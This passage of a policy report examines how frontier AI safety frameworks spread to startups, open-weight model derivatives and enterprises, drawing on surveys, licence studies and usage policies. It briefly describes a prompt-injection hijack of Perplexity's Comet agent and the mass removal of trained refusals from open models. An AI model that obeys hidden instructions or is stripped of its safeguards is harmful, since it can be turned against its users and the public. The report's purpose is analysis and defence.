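| Turned down business | 37 | 23 points |
| Dropped training data | 33 | 15 points |
| Dismissed an employee | 10 | 10 points |

More than half of the startups with principles, at least 47 companies, had taken at least one of these steps. A later version of the study, *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (2022), adds that startups with principles were more likely to seek expert advice and look for more diverse data. The principles evidently affected what many of these firms did. The last column of the table is harder to interpret because only startups with principles answered these questions, so part of each gap may exist because more of the data-sharing startups had principles.

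Bessen and colleagues think startups probably follow norms set by technology firms or by their customers' industries. A large firm might pass its norms on through a startup accelerator or along with its cloud services. It might also prefer to share data with startups that already have principles, to limit its own liability. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations with a survey taken at a single moment, because it doesn't show whether the principles or the partnership came first. Well-run startups might also be better at both adopting principles and forming partnerships, without either leading to the other.

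Startups that had adapted to the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, were 24 percentage points more likely to have principles, almost exactly the gap associated with large technology firms. This suggests that large firms have no special influence and that any outside party that makes demands on startups may have a similar effect.

The 58% figure is probably too high, because founders with nothing to report may have ignored the survey. The researchers corrected for younger firms and firms outside California being more likely to reply, but they could not correct for how much each founder cared about ethics.

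The evidence on investors is mixed. The study's abstract says that startups with later-stage institutional funding were more likely to have principles, but in its main regressions they were 25 points less likely. Impink (2024) returned to the question in *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development*, using 376 startups. Having a policy was not associated with more funding, but costly actions, including dropping data and turning down business, were. Spence's signaling model would predict this, since any startup can write a policy. However, Impink does not report how strong the association is, and the causation may run the other way, because a startup that investors already like can more easily afford to turn a customer away.

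### How founders handle outside pressure

Winecoff and Watkins interviewed 23 entrepreneurs and found that founders respond differently to different outside demands. Most of those who discussed privacy law supported it, and some protected users' data before any strict law applied to them. They already believed in privacy, so they wanted to do what the rules required anyway.

They were much less happy with the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical uses of AI. Nearly all who had dealt with the FDA found its approval process expensive or unpredictable, and some looked for loopholes or grey areas. One startup moved away from products that its founder thought could save lives, partly because of the cost of approval. Another founder, however, saw a commercial benefit, because customers trusted FDA approval more than they trusted statistics.

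Some founders gave investors and clients the impressive numbers they wanted. One explained that people expected accuracy of at least 90%, so if the model fell short when the right answer had to be among its top three guesses, the company could count the top five instead. Another founder had trained a model on more varied data so that it would work for more people, but it then looked worse than competitors' models that had been tested on easier data.

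A few founders resisted openly. One refused client requests that made the company uncomfortable and looked for investors who would accept the lost sales. Others raised money from the public instead of venture capitalists.

These interviews weren't about catastrophic risk, but they suggest how startups might treat a safety framework. Founders who take that risk seriously may adopt one with little prompting, while others may treat it like FDA approval or choose whichever benchmark makes their model look safest. Investors who accept accuracy scores without asking what they measure will probably do the same with safety scores.

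### The investors' pledge

In November 2023, a group of investors tried to bring leading AI developers' commitments to startups. Responsible Innovation Labs, a non-profit founded by Hemant Taneja of the venture capital firm General Catalyst, had concluded that existing AI initiatives did not focus enough on startups or win their support, according to its *Overview*. Its adviser Lauren Wagner said in Fortune's *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage responsible AI use* (2023) that big companies have whole teams for responsible AI, while early-stage companies have none.

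The group wrote five voluntary commitments for startups and investors, with a 15-page guide to carrying them out. Signatories would:

- secure support for responsible AI within the company, including internal governance
- be transparent about their AI systems and document them
- forecast risks and benefits
- audit and test products for safety
- keep making improvements

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, who helped launch the pledge, presented it as building on the White House commitments. GovTech's *Tech Leaders Release AI Safety Principles With Federal Backing* quotes her as saying that promises from the biggest companies were not enough. Axios' *Commerce boosts new effort on responsible AI for startups* (2023) reported that 35 investors, including Bain Capital and Lux Capital, had signed.

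The announcement drew fierce criticism. Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz is one of Silicon Valley's best-known investors, reposted it with the words "Absolutely not." According to PYMNTS (2023), some people in AI cancelled meetings with venture capital firms because they thought such pledges endangered open-source research and helped large companies capture regulators. Others doubted that investors could audit a model. Taneja replied the next day that he wanted to preserve open source, and promised that government would hear from founders as well as companies with lobbyists.

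Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, objected more specifically that nobody can ensure the safety of a general-purpose model, and that trying to do so is likely to make it less safe. He was right that no test can guarantee safety. An if-then commitment avoids this problem because it covers only a particular danger. The investors' pledge was much broader, which made it easier both to sign and to criticize.

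The pledge kept spreading among investors despite the backlash. By February 2024 more than 100 venture funds and other organisations had signed, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Venture Coalition Commitments Encourage Responsible AI Development in Absence of Regulatory Guidance*. The law firm expected these investors to start asking startups for detailed testing plans and evidence that someone had tried to break the product. If they did, the pledge would have become a condition of funding, which is far stronger than a signature. But the pledge had no clear means of enforcement, and we can't tell from the number of signatories whether any startup changed how it tested a product.

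There is little evidence of what happened after the 2023 pledge. Responsible Innovation Labs survived, and the Ford Foundation's *Responsible Innovation Labs, Inc* records a grant of $500,000 for its general work from March 2025 to December 2026. The pledge apparently did not solve investors' difficulty in keeping up with AI. Other organisations have since produced their own toolkit for investors because, according to Project Liberty's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI*, investors kept saying that AI was moving faster than their checks on companies.

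### METR's template, step by step

METR took a narrower approach with its template for developers whose models are behind the frontier. A startup that adopted it would proceed roughly like this:

1. It runs public benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, and of skills related to weapons, hacking and AI research. It sets a limit for each test in advance, and the model must stay below all of them.
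2. It estimates how much more computing would take its models over a limit, and discusses the results with an outside auditor every three to six months.
3. If a model reaches any limit, or has had special training on biological or chemical data, a designated person tells the chief executive, the auditor and the staff that the stricter rules now apply.
4. The startup tests for the dangerous ability itself, trying as hard as an attacker who had stolen the model would. It might, for example, compare how well non-experts do harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model's help.
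5. If it can't rule out the danger, it adds the required safeguards or halts. It must also stop frontier development if it can't confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security is good enough.
6. It tests again after a fourfold increase in effective computing, and at least every six months. Before scaling up its leading model, it needs a third party to approve a written argument that doing so is safe.

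The first two steps take few resources, and the template requires little else for a model that is far behind the leaders. The later steps are much harder for a small company. A startup whose model could automate AI research would need security against the top-priority operations of state hackers. Holden Karnofsky doubted that even Anthropic could achieve this without a long pause. A startup that had promised to add safeguards or halt would therefore, in practice, have to halt.

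A startup would also need to choose its limits carefully. On one biology benchmark in the template, the average expert scores 38.4% and OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, scores 33%. A startup that set its limit "significantly below" both, as METR suggests, might cross it with its next model.

### Magic, a startup with a framework

Magic, which develops AI for writing code, is almost certainly the smallest company on METR's list of published frameworks. It dates from 2022, and Built In's *Magic (magic.dev)* gives its size as 47 employees. Magic published its AGI Readiness Policy in 2024, before METR's template, which cites work from that December. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.)

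Magic's policy also works in two stages. The company would track its models' scores on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming skill. Once a model scored above 50%, Magic would have to add a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations to its policy before substantial further development or public release. That threshold was close to the best score available at the time, since METR's template lists 48.8% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Magic could therefore put off the expensive evaluations until it had nearly caught up with the leaders, which seems reasonable for a company of its size.

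By September 2026 Magic had caught up in at least one respect. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a model that beat every publicly available open base model (one not yet trained further to become a product) at predicting text. The training run cost about $4 million. It used roughly ten times as much computing as an earlier run, which had used about half as much as OpenAI's GPT-3. The total was around 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a sixtieth of California's.

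A model that predicts text well is not necessarily good at programming or at anything dangerous, a point Anthropic's Jared Kaplan made about limits on pretraining loss. But if Magic turns this model into a coding product, the model will very likely score above 50% on LiveCodeBench, and the second stage of the policy will apply. It is unclear whether Magic has prepared the evaluations it promised. METR's listing confirms only that the policy exists, and neither the White House study nor the AI Safety Index covers the company.

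### Startups that build agents

Many AI startups build on a leading developer's model and never train a large model of their own. Their products are agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with limited supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Most of the agents that didn't come from frontier companies or Chinese developers relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini.

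The developers of 15 of the 30 agents in the Index refer to a safety framework, and ten agents have no documented framework. The real rate of copying is lower than one half because several of the agents, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, belong to the leading developers whose frameworks others might copy, and because the Index also counts general "trust" frameworks. For example, it counts the Chinese developer Z.ai as having a framework, although Z.ai has not published the one it promised at Seoul.

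Information on actual safety work is scarcer. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Claude Code was the only agent with all eight, while Manus and the agent from Moonshot AI had one each. Only four agents had a system card of their own, and only three had documented testing by outsiders. By contrast, all but five had a documented compliance standard, such as the security certifications that business customers often ask for. Agent developers seem willing to accept outside checks when sales depend on them.

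Developers who build agents on models from OpenAI or Anthropic can rely on those companies' tests for some risks, but an agent can cause harm in ways that a chatbot can't. Comet, a browser from the startup Perplexity, carries out tasks on websites without stopping for approval once a user has started it. Security researchers showed in 2025 that instructions hidden in a web page could hijack it. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Comet as an agent and no outside testing. Safety frameworks address catastrophes rather than hijacked browsers, but the case shows why a supplier's tests of a model can't show whether the finished product is safe.

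The Index probably makes the industry look better than it is, because it leaves out most small startups. To be included, an agent had to be popular, or its developer had to be worth at least $1 billion or belong to certain prominent groups. But an empty entry means only that the researchers found nothing public, and a company may test its agent without saying so. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found plenty of information about what agents could do and little about their safety. The two editions chose their agents differently, so comparing them can't show whether disclosure has improved.

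### Do weak models need frontier safeguards?

Small developers have a good reason not to copy a whole framework. If a model helps a would-be attacker no more than the free models already available, it would be a waste of money to run a controlled trial with biosecurity consultants or build elaborate security for its weights. METR's template allows for this.

The argument works only for weak models, and a company's size is a poor guide to how weak its models are. Magic's $4 million training run is one counterexample. Specialised biology models, which predict or design things like proteins, are another, because a model may be excellent at that work and useless as a chatbot. METR's template therefore applies its stricter rules to these models whatever their benchmark scores, and warns that biological design tools may need further tests and safeguards that it does not describe.

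Few developers of biological AI tools have adopted anything similar. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* cites a survey of 375 such tools, only 3% of which had any safeguards. Most of the others may not need them, because much biological modelling has no obvious use in a weapon. But someone has to judge this for each tool, and leading developers' frameworks offer little help, since their tests mostly measure how much a general-purpose model helps a person with limited training.

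A developer can also be well behind its rivals and still have a dangerous model. A company that trails today's leaders by a year might have a model as capable as Opus 4, which Anthropic could not rule out as dangerous in May 2025, and could truthfully describe it as far from the frontier. METR's template addresses this by fixing the comparison date, so the standard does not loosen as the leaders advance.

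The company might answer that equally capable models are already free to download, so releasing one more makes little difference. That will sometimes be true, but each developer can use the previous developer's release to justify its own. Competitor clauses rely on the same reasoning and have the same weakness.

A startup that wants to skip the expensive parts of a safety framework because its model is weak should at least be able to demonstrate that weakness. Running a few public benchmarks and publishing the scores costs very little compared with training the model. Low scores would give the startup a sound case, but if it publishes none, its customers have to take its word.

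## Do safety terms survive when open models are modified and passed on?

Many startups and hobbyists modify open-weight models and publish the results. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing them. One IBM language model had 146 descendants there, and its family spanned five generations.

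A typical chain starts when a company such as Meta or Google publishes a model's weights. Someone else fine-tunes the model (trains it further on new data) or compresses it to run on a laptop, then uploads the result. An application developer builds a product on that version. Three things could pass down the chain: the licence's restrictions on use, the documentation of the model's risks, and the refusals of dangerous requests that the original developer trained into the model. An uploader can easily keep some of these and drop others, for example by removing the refusals but leaving the licence in place.

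### Licences that restrict use

Traditional open-source licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let people use software for any purpose. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed licences that forbid particular uses, so that developers could share their work and still set legally enforceable limits.

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* that the share of licensed models on Hugging Face using Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs) rose from 1% in September 2022 to 24%, or 41,700 models, in January 2024. A few prominent projects, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion, and models derived from them drove this growth. Many people evidently followed the licenses' requirement to pass on the restrictions along with the model.

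The licences' restrictions overlap only partly with safety frameworks. Nearly all of the seven licences that McDuff and colleagues compared forbid discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but only some mention malware or military uses.

The share of models under these licences has since fallen. Adding the similar Llama 2 licence brings the January 2024 share to 26%. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts AI-specific licences at 19% of licensed models in April 2025. The number of models under such licences had more than doubled, to about 115,000, but the number under other licences had grown faster. The two studies define the category slightly differently, so the size of the drop is uncertain. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) also found a decline among popular models that account for half of all Hugging Face downloads.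 Models whose licence includes a use policy fell from 14.5% of those downloads in 2023 to 9.7% in 2025.

Some large developers have loosened their terms themselves. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced in April that the new version of its open model would carry the Apache 2.0 licence. Earlier versions came with a list of prohibited uses, and developers had long complained about Google's terms, according to *Google Launches Truly Open Source Gemma 4*. An older NVIDIA licence ends users' rights if they bypass a model's safety guardrail without adding a similar one. A newer agreement from NVIDIA (2026), dated the same day as Google's announcement, describes the company's models as "intended to be used permissively".

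Competition may have played a part. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Alibaba's Qwen models, mostly under Apache 2.0, made up 19.2% of the list, compared with 3.4% for Gemma. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the licences nor the model cards (the documentation published with the models) mention it. Only 21.2% of the 500 models referred to a use policy, so most had no such restrictions to pass on.

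### How often the restrictions disappear

Laufer and colleagues compared the licences in 320,065 pairs, each a parent model and a model derived from it. The licence changed in 15% of pairs, mostly from restrictive terms to looser ones. Gemma's licence, for example, most often changed to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which restricts use. The other 85% of pairs kept the same licence, but this is limited evidence that safety terms survive, because many of the parents had permissive licences with no restrictions to lose.

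Jewitt and colleagues traced 9,112 popular models to applications on GitHub, where programmers share code. They checked that each program loaded the model rather than just mentioning it in a comment. Of 362,424 links between a model and an application, 35.5% had conflicting licences. Among applications built on models with AI-specific licences, only 0.4% kept such a licence.

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. Conflicts appear in 3.2% of links under an EU compatibility table and in 1.1% under one from an earlier study. Jewitt and colleagues rightly argue that the EU's table misses the terms of AI-specific licences, but their own figure may overstate how many developers break those terms. A program that loads a model by its Hugging Face name usually fetches it from its page there, where the model's own licence still applies, so an MIT licence on the program need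 not be a claim to relicense the model. The study is better evidence that downstream licences omit restrictions than that developers violate them.

### A licence lost in two steps

An older Gemma model shows how safety terms can carry over to modified versions. Anyone who passes on a modified version must include a copy of Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which prohibit sexual chatbots, among other things. People who modify the model may add their own terms, as long as these do not conflict with Google's.

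1. A hobbyist fine-tunes the model for role-play and uploads it with an Apache 2.0 label and no copy of Google's terms.
2. A startup that wants to build a sexual chatbot finds the model, sees the label and builds its product. It publishes its own code under the MIT licence.

The startup may have acted in good faith, and its customers see nothing that mentions Google's restrictions. Several others could have noticed the problem:

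| Who | What they would have had to do |
|---|---|
| The hobbyist | Read the terms that came with the model |
| Hugging Face | Compare the new model's label with its parent's |
| The startup | Look up the parent model and read its licence |
| Google | Search through the model's descendants for wrong labels |

Hugging Face is in the best position to catch the mistake. Uploaders often name the parent model in a standard field, so software could compare the two models' labels once, before thousands of people download the new version. The software could also suggest a correction. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that found a suitable licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications. In this example, though, the startup would have seen from a correct label that it needed to choose another model.

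### Documentation without content

Safety information also decreases as models are modified and passed on. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card is about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it. About 30% of derived models have cards whose wording suggests that software generated them.

A card may also have a risk section that contains no information. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) searched 461,181 model cards and found risk sections in 64,116 of them, or 14%. Of these sections, 96% were exact duplicates. In about 53,000 cases, the developer had left the standard template's request to describe the risks unanswered. Only 9,668 cards, 2% of the total, had a risk section with any substance.

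Many of these developers may never have looked at the section their software created. That is probably a better explanation than symbolic adoption, though the result looks like an extreme case of it.

A short model card can be adequate. Someone who only compresses a model may need to do little more than link to the original documentation. Copying the original model's safety results in full could mislead people if the modified model behaves differently. Chae and colleagues therefore propose a safety card that records which models influenced the new one and how it behaves under realistic attempts at misuse.

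Popularity doesn't seem to lead to better documentation. Among the 500 models studied, the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much the model cards covered safety and governance. The developer mattered more, and Meta and Google generally wrote more than Alibaba. However, the researchers measured coverage by counting keywords, and a card can mention biological weapons without reporting any tests.

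### The loss of trained refusals

A model's tendency to refuse some requests is stored in its weights, so an exact copy keeps it even if nobody reads the licence or the model card. But Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken this tendency even when the person doing it doesn't intend to make the model less safe.

Other people remove models' refusals on purpose. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models altered in this way that were published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies. From November 2025, new ones appeared almost four times as fast as before because removing refusals had become much easier. An earlier study that 10a Labs cites found that such models complied with 74% of unsafe requests.

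10a Labs also found 1,643 applications that used or recommended these models. It classified 25% as malicious by design and the rest as ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. These counts are approximate, because an AI model did the sorting and nobody measured its accuracy, and they cover only public pages. The modified models are a tiny fraction of everything on Hugging Face, but many models there, such as image classifiers, never had refusals to remove.

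Taking down a modified model may not make it unavailable, because compressed copies are often posted under other people's accounts. There were 2.4 such copies for every original. Three accounts had made 52% of them, so 10a Labs expects that action against the people making copies would affect availability more than action against the many people who remove refusals. The EU's rules for developers rarely apply to people who make small changes to a model.

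A developer that releases weights can't count on refusals as a lasting safeguard, because other people can modify the model to remove them. Mistral's high refusal rate for Large 4, for example, applies to the version the company released and may not hold for modified versions. Before release, the developer needs to know what the model could help an attacker do without refusals. If that would be unacceptable, a licence won't make the release safe.

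### Carelessness, intent and weak enforcement

Carelessness probably explains much of the loss of licence terms, because people neglect even terms that take almost no effort to follow. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked 4,077 models with MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD labels. These licences require little more than a copy of the licence text and the copyright notice, but 95.8% of the models lacked the full text. Among applications built on models that had both, only 5.75% kept the model's notice. Few developers gain anything by leaving out a notice, so ignorance or convenience is a more likely explanation than evasion.

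In the same study, 74.2% of the GitHub applications included the full licence text and copyright notice for their own code, compared with 3.2% of the models. On Hugging Face, an uploader can declare a licence with a label without adding the text.

Laufer and colleagues found a strong drift towards looser terms, whereas carelessness alone would probably produce changes in both directions. Some people may drop restrictions deliberately so that more developers will use their model. But a habit of choosing the familiar MIT or Apache licence would produce the same drift without any wish to break the rules. Intent is much clearer when a model's refusals are removed, since anyone who advertises a model as "uncensored" knows they are gone.

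People who break the terms have faced few consequences from developers. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that no model creator had sued for damages or an injunction over a breach, and that companies had only suspended some accounts. No developer had sued even when people used open image generators to make sexual images of others without their consent, which the licences almost universally forbid. San Francisco's city attorney did sue websites over such images.

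Large AI companies can afford lawyers, so Henderson and Lemley suspect that the main obstacle to enforcement is the law itself. Copyright may not cover model weights, in which case the developer has few rights to license. A contract could still bind the people who accepted it, but not necessarily anyone who received the model later. The startup in the Gemma example never dealt with Google. By mislabelling the model, the hobbyist hid Google's restrictions from the startup and may also have made them impossible to enforce against it.

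### Should use restrictions survive?

Many supporters of open models would not mind losing these terms. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, rejects licences that exclude particular fields of use. Henderson and Lemley add that restrictions can discourage good-faith research, and that companies also use them to stop customers from building competing models. Both would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid.

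That is a strong argument against vague or self-serving terms. It also applies to some of the most serious dangers, because a licence that forbids building a biological weapon adds little to the criminal law and won't stop anyone prepared to break that law. Use restrictions matter more for legal but risky uses, such as medical advice from a system that nobody has approved for it. A company that wants to behave well may avoid such a use if it sees the restriction, so losing the licence removes a modest safeguard.

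Chae and colleagues reply that a use policy can shape expectations without a lawsuit. Platforms could make people acknowledge the risks before they download a model, and remove models that repeatedly turn up in documented misuse. Few models have such a gate so far. Those that required users to accept conditions, and in some cases to share information about themselves, made up 3.6% of the downloads that Longpre and colleagues studied in 2025. A gate also stops working once someone uploads a copy elsewhere without one.

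Google still applies its Prohibited Use Policy to people who use Gemma 4 through its own service, according to a reply to Dawid_M in the Google developer forum thread *GEMMA API. Important question*. Google can cut off customers who break the policy there, which it can't do to people who run their own copy of the model.

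## Do the leaders' norms reach the enterprises that deploy AI?

The laws that require safety frameworks don't cover a bank, retailer or insurer that only uses someone else's model. If the leaders' norms reach these companies, it is through contracts, safeguards built into the model, auditors and insurers.

### Usage policies

A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a provider's models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers businesses that build on Claude, customers who access it through a cloud provider, and the people who use those customers' products. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

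Part of the usage policy covers the same dangers as Anthropic's safety framework. Customers may not use Claude to develop biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons or to break into computer systems, and they may not try to get round its safeguards. But the framework governs Anthropic's own conduct, and the usage policy doesn't require customers to set capability thresholds or test for dangerous abilities. A company with no plans to develop weapons, such as a bank, can obey the weapons ban without changing anything it does.

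The rules that do affect ordinary businesses concern more familiar harms. If Claude recommends a decision about someone's loan, insurance, job or medical treatment, a qualified person must usually review the recommendation and have the authority to change it. The business must also tell the person affected that it used AI. Public-facing chatbots must disclose that they are AI. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* limited the high-risk rules to outputs that consumers see. The current rules apply when Claude gives advice or helps make decisions about an individual, so they clearly cover an employer that uses it internally to rank job applicants.

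Developers use contracts to extend these rules to their customers and their customers' users. In its terms for Claude on Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) asked customers to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that their own users complied. Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, a newer agreement for schools, is firmer and allows the customer and its users to use the service only in compliance with the policy. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement makes business customers responsible for all activity under their accounts and forbids them to let users break OpenAI's policies or bypass its safety measures.

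Thomson Reuters, which sells software to lawyers, hosts an older Anthropic policy at a web address that labels it a third-party restriction. This suggests that Thomson Reuters passes the policy on to its customers. Anthropic's rules could therefore bind a law firm that has never dealt with Anthropic.

Anthropic monitors use and can warn, limit or suspend customers, but it can enforce some rules much more easily than others. Under its terms for Claude on Amazon's cloud, Anthropic receives data such as the volume of use and notices of harmful content, but not the customer's own content. A run of requests about weapons might show up in that data, but it would not be possible to tell from it whether a claims handler really reviewed a recommendation or clicked "approve" after two seconds. Anthropic therefore has to rely largely on customers' honesty for the rules that demand the most of them.

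### Safeguards the customer never installed

A developer's safety framework reaches enterprises most directly through the models they deploy, without any action on their part. When Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4 needed filters against biological misuse, a retailer whose chatbot ran on that model got the filters too, whether or not it had read Anthropic's framework.

Only a few customers are likely to notice these safeguards. A drug company or security firm may find that the filters block legitimate work. Anthropic lets such customers apply for adjusted safeguards through its Life Sciences Verification Program and Cyber Verification Program. Applicants must show that they meet the program's conditions, which exposes them to more of the framework's reasoning than most enterprises see.

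Customers also inherit any weakening of the safeguards. If a provider relaxes its filters after a rival does, every product built on its model may become less protected, even though none of its customers decided to copy anyone. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a customer may leave if an update materially reduces what the service can do or how secure it is. Neither ground clearly covers a change to the Preparedness Framework that lets OpenAI release a more dangerous model.

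### What buyers ask for

Before signing a contract, large companies often send suppliers a questionnaire, typically about security and data protection. OpenAI's agreement lets a customer request, once a year, an independent auditor's confidential report on OpenAI's security controls.

That report overlaps only slightly with a safety framework. Good access controls can help protect model weights as well as customers' data, but a security audit need not cover whether the model helps people make weapons. A buyer who wants to know that can read the system card, which is usually public. Buyers could also add two questions to their questionnaires with almost no effort: which capability thresholds the model has reached, and which safeguards the supplier applies as a result.

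OpenAI's contract gives customers a financial reason to focus first on how the model performs in their own business. It makes them solely responsible for judging whether the output is accurate and suitable. With some exceptions, it also limits OpenAI's liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If a retailer pays $200,000 a year and loses $5 million because its agent gives customers the wrong refunds, it could usually recover no more than $200,000, or 4% of the loss, and perhaps nothing. The retailer therefore has good reason to test the agent's refunds, but much less reason to investigate how the underlying model performs on virology tasks.

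Small buyers may have to accept whatever terms the supplier offers. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the US government's civilian agencies, proposed a contract clause that would make contractors responsible for their AI suppliers' compliance. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company selling document software to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have to certify that its AI provider complied with every part of the clause, although its only agreement with that provider was a set of click-through terms it could not negotiate. The certificate would look like evidence that someone had checked the provider, though the company might have had no way to do so.

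The draft would also have overridden suppliers' safety policies, so procurement can evidently remove a provider's safeguards as well as require them. It would have given the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred models from refusing requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies. The GSA dropped both provisions in June, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

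### Certificates and insurance

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organisations manage AI, requires them to assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit themselves and correct the problems they find. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard. These requirements resemble the accountability part of a safety framework, but the standard does not set a level of dangerous capability at which the organisation has to stop.

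The standard also did not come from the leading AI developers. Anthropic obtained certification in January 2025, more than a year after publishing its first framework. It was adopting a general management norm that a hospital or bank could adopt too.

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, comes closer to the frameworks. Most of it covers business customers' worries, such as leaked data, hijacked agents and false answers, but its provisions also include guardrails against cyberattacks and CBRN misuse. An agent developer might be able to meet those provisions by relying on its model provider's filters, in which case the certificate would confirm that it had inherited the safeguards. Rune Kvist, a co-founder of the company, previously worked at Anthropic. This fits DiMaggio and Powell's idea that people carry professional norms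 from one employer to the next, although Kvist's career alone doesn't prove that the standard drew on Anthropic's framework.

Insurers can encourage companies to meet such a standard by covering only those that do, or by charging them less. AIUC was set up to combine certification with insurance for AI agents. But an insurer that finds AI risks hard to price can also exclude them. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. An exclusion leaves customers to bear their own losses, with no guidance on how to avoid them. Even a well-designed policy would probably focus on losses the insurer might have to pay for, such as a wrongly cancelled order. Losses from the worst catastrophes that safety frameworks address could exceed any policy's limit.

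### What surveys can tell us

Surveys show that many companies are working on AI governance, but the number of companies with policies is weak evidence of where those policies came from. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals and the software company Credo AI, surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and found that 77% of their organisations were working on AI governance. IBM's 2025 *Cost of a Data Breach Report*, based on research by the Ponemon Institute at 600 organisations that had suffered a breach, found that 63% had no AI governance policy or were still developing one.

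These figures are compatible because "working on" governance includes companies that haven't finished. Neither sample represents businesses in general. The first drew on people with a professional interest in governance, and the second included only organisations that had had a security failure. IBM and Credo AI both sell governance software, so they benefit if companies believe they need more of it.

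A company could answer "yes" when a survey asks whether it has an AI policy just because it tells staff not to paste customer records into a chatbot. To measure the influence of Anthropic or OpenAI, researchers would need to ask which documents the company had used and then check whether its policy contained anything from them. Asking whether a manager had heard of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would not be enough.

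The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a more natural source for a deployer. NIST published it in January 2023, eight months before Anthropic's policy, for organisations of any kind. It groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. A bank can use it to decide who is responsible for a chatbot, describe whom the chatbot might harm, test it and fix the problems, whereas most of Anthropic's policy would be irrelevant to those tasks.

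NIST's framework also has legal value. A Texas law passed in 2025 can give a company a defence if it finds a violation through its own review and substantially follows NIST's guidance for generative AI or another recognised framework. Citing Anthropic's framework might not provide the same protection. NIST has probably had more influence on deployers than any developer's framework. Its 2024 guidance on generative AI does overlap a little with the leading developers' frameworks, since both address the risk of AI helping with CBRN weapons. A company may therefore consider that risk because it follows NIST, without having followed the developers.

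### An insurer's claims agent

A hypothetical American home insurer uses Claude as a customer-service agent to answer questions, collect photographs of damage and recommend how much to pay. The insurer's safeguards come from several places.

| Safeguard | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Refusals and filters that block help with weapons or hacking | Model provider |
| Telling customers that they are talking to an AI | Provider's usage policy, and the law in some places |
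| Review before the insurer reduces or refuses a claim | Required by the provider's usage policy, carried out by the insurer's staff |
| Fair handling of claims and protection of personal data | Insurance and privacy law |
| A written programme for managing AI and checking suppliers | State insurance regulators, where they have adopted national guidance on AI |
| Limits on payments, tests on past claims, logs and a way to switch the agent off | Insurer's own staff |

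Only the first row comes directly from a safety framework. The second and third reach the insurer through Anthropic's usage policy but address different harms. The measures in the last row depend most on the insurer's own judgement and are the most likely to catch an ordinary mistake.

Suppose a customer claims $4,000 for water damage. If the AI agent recommends paying all of it, Anthropic's policy does not require a human review, provided the law permits skipping one. If the agent recommends paying $2,500, a qualified person must review the recommendation before the insurer acts on it, because a partial payment is not wholly favourable under Anthropic's policy. The insurer must also tell the customer that it used AI.

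This rule could be expensive to follow. If the insurer handles 10,000 claims a month and the agent recommends reducing or refusing 30% of them, staff must review 3,000. At ten minutes each, that takes 500 hours, or roughly three full-time employees. The insurer could save 450 of those hours by reducing each review to a one-minute formality, which Anthropic would find hard to detect. Meyer and Rowan's account of organisations that keep a policy while their practice departs from it would apply to the insurer as well as it does to the developers.

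### Does the insurer inherit safety?

An insurer that deploys AI largely relies on the developer to guard against catastrophic misuse. It makes sense for Anthropic to test for biological dangers once and protect thousands of customers, since few insurers could run such a test and most would learn nothing about their own business from it.

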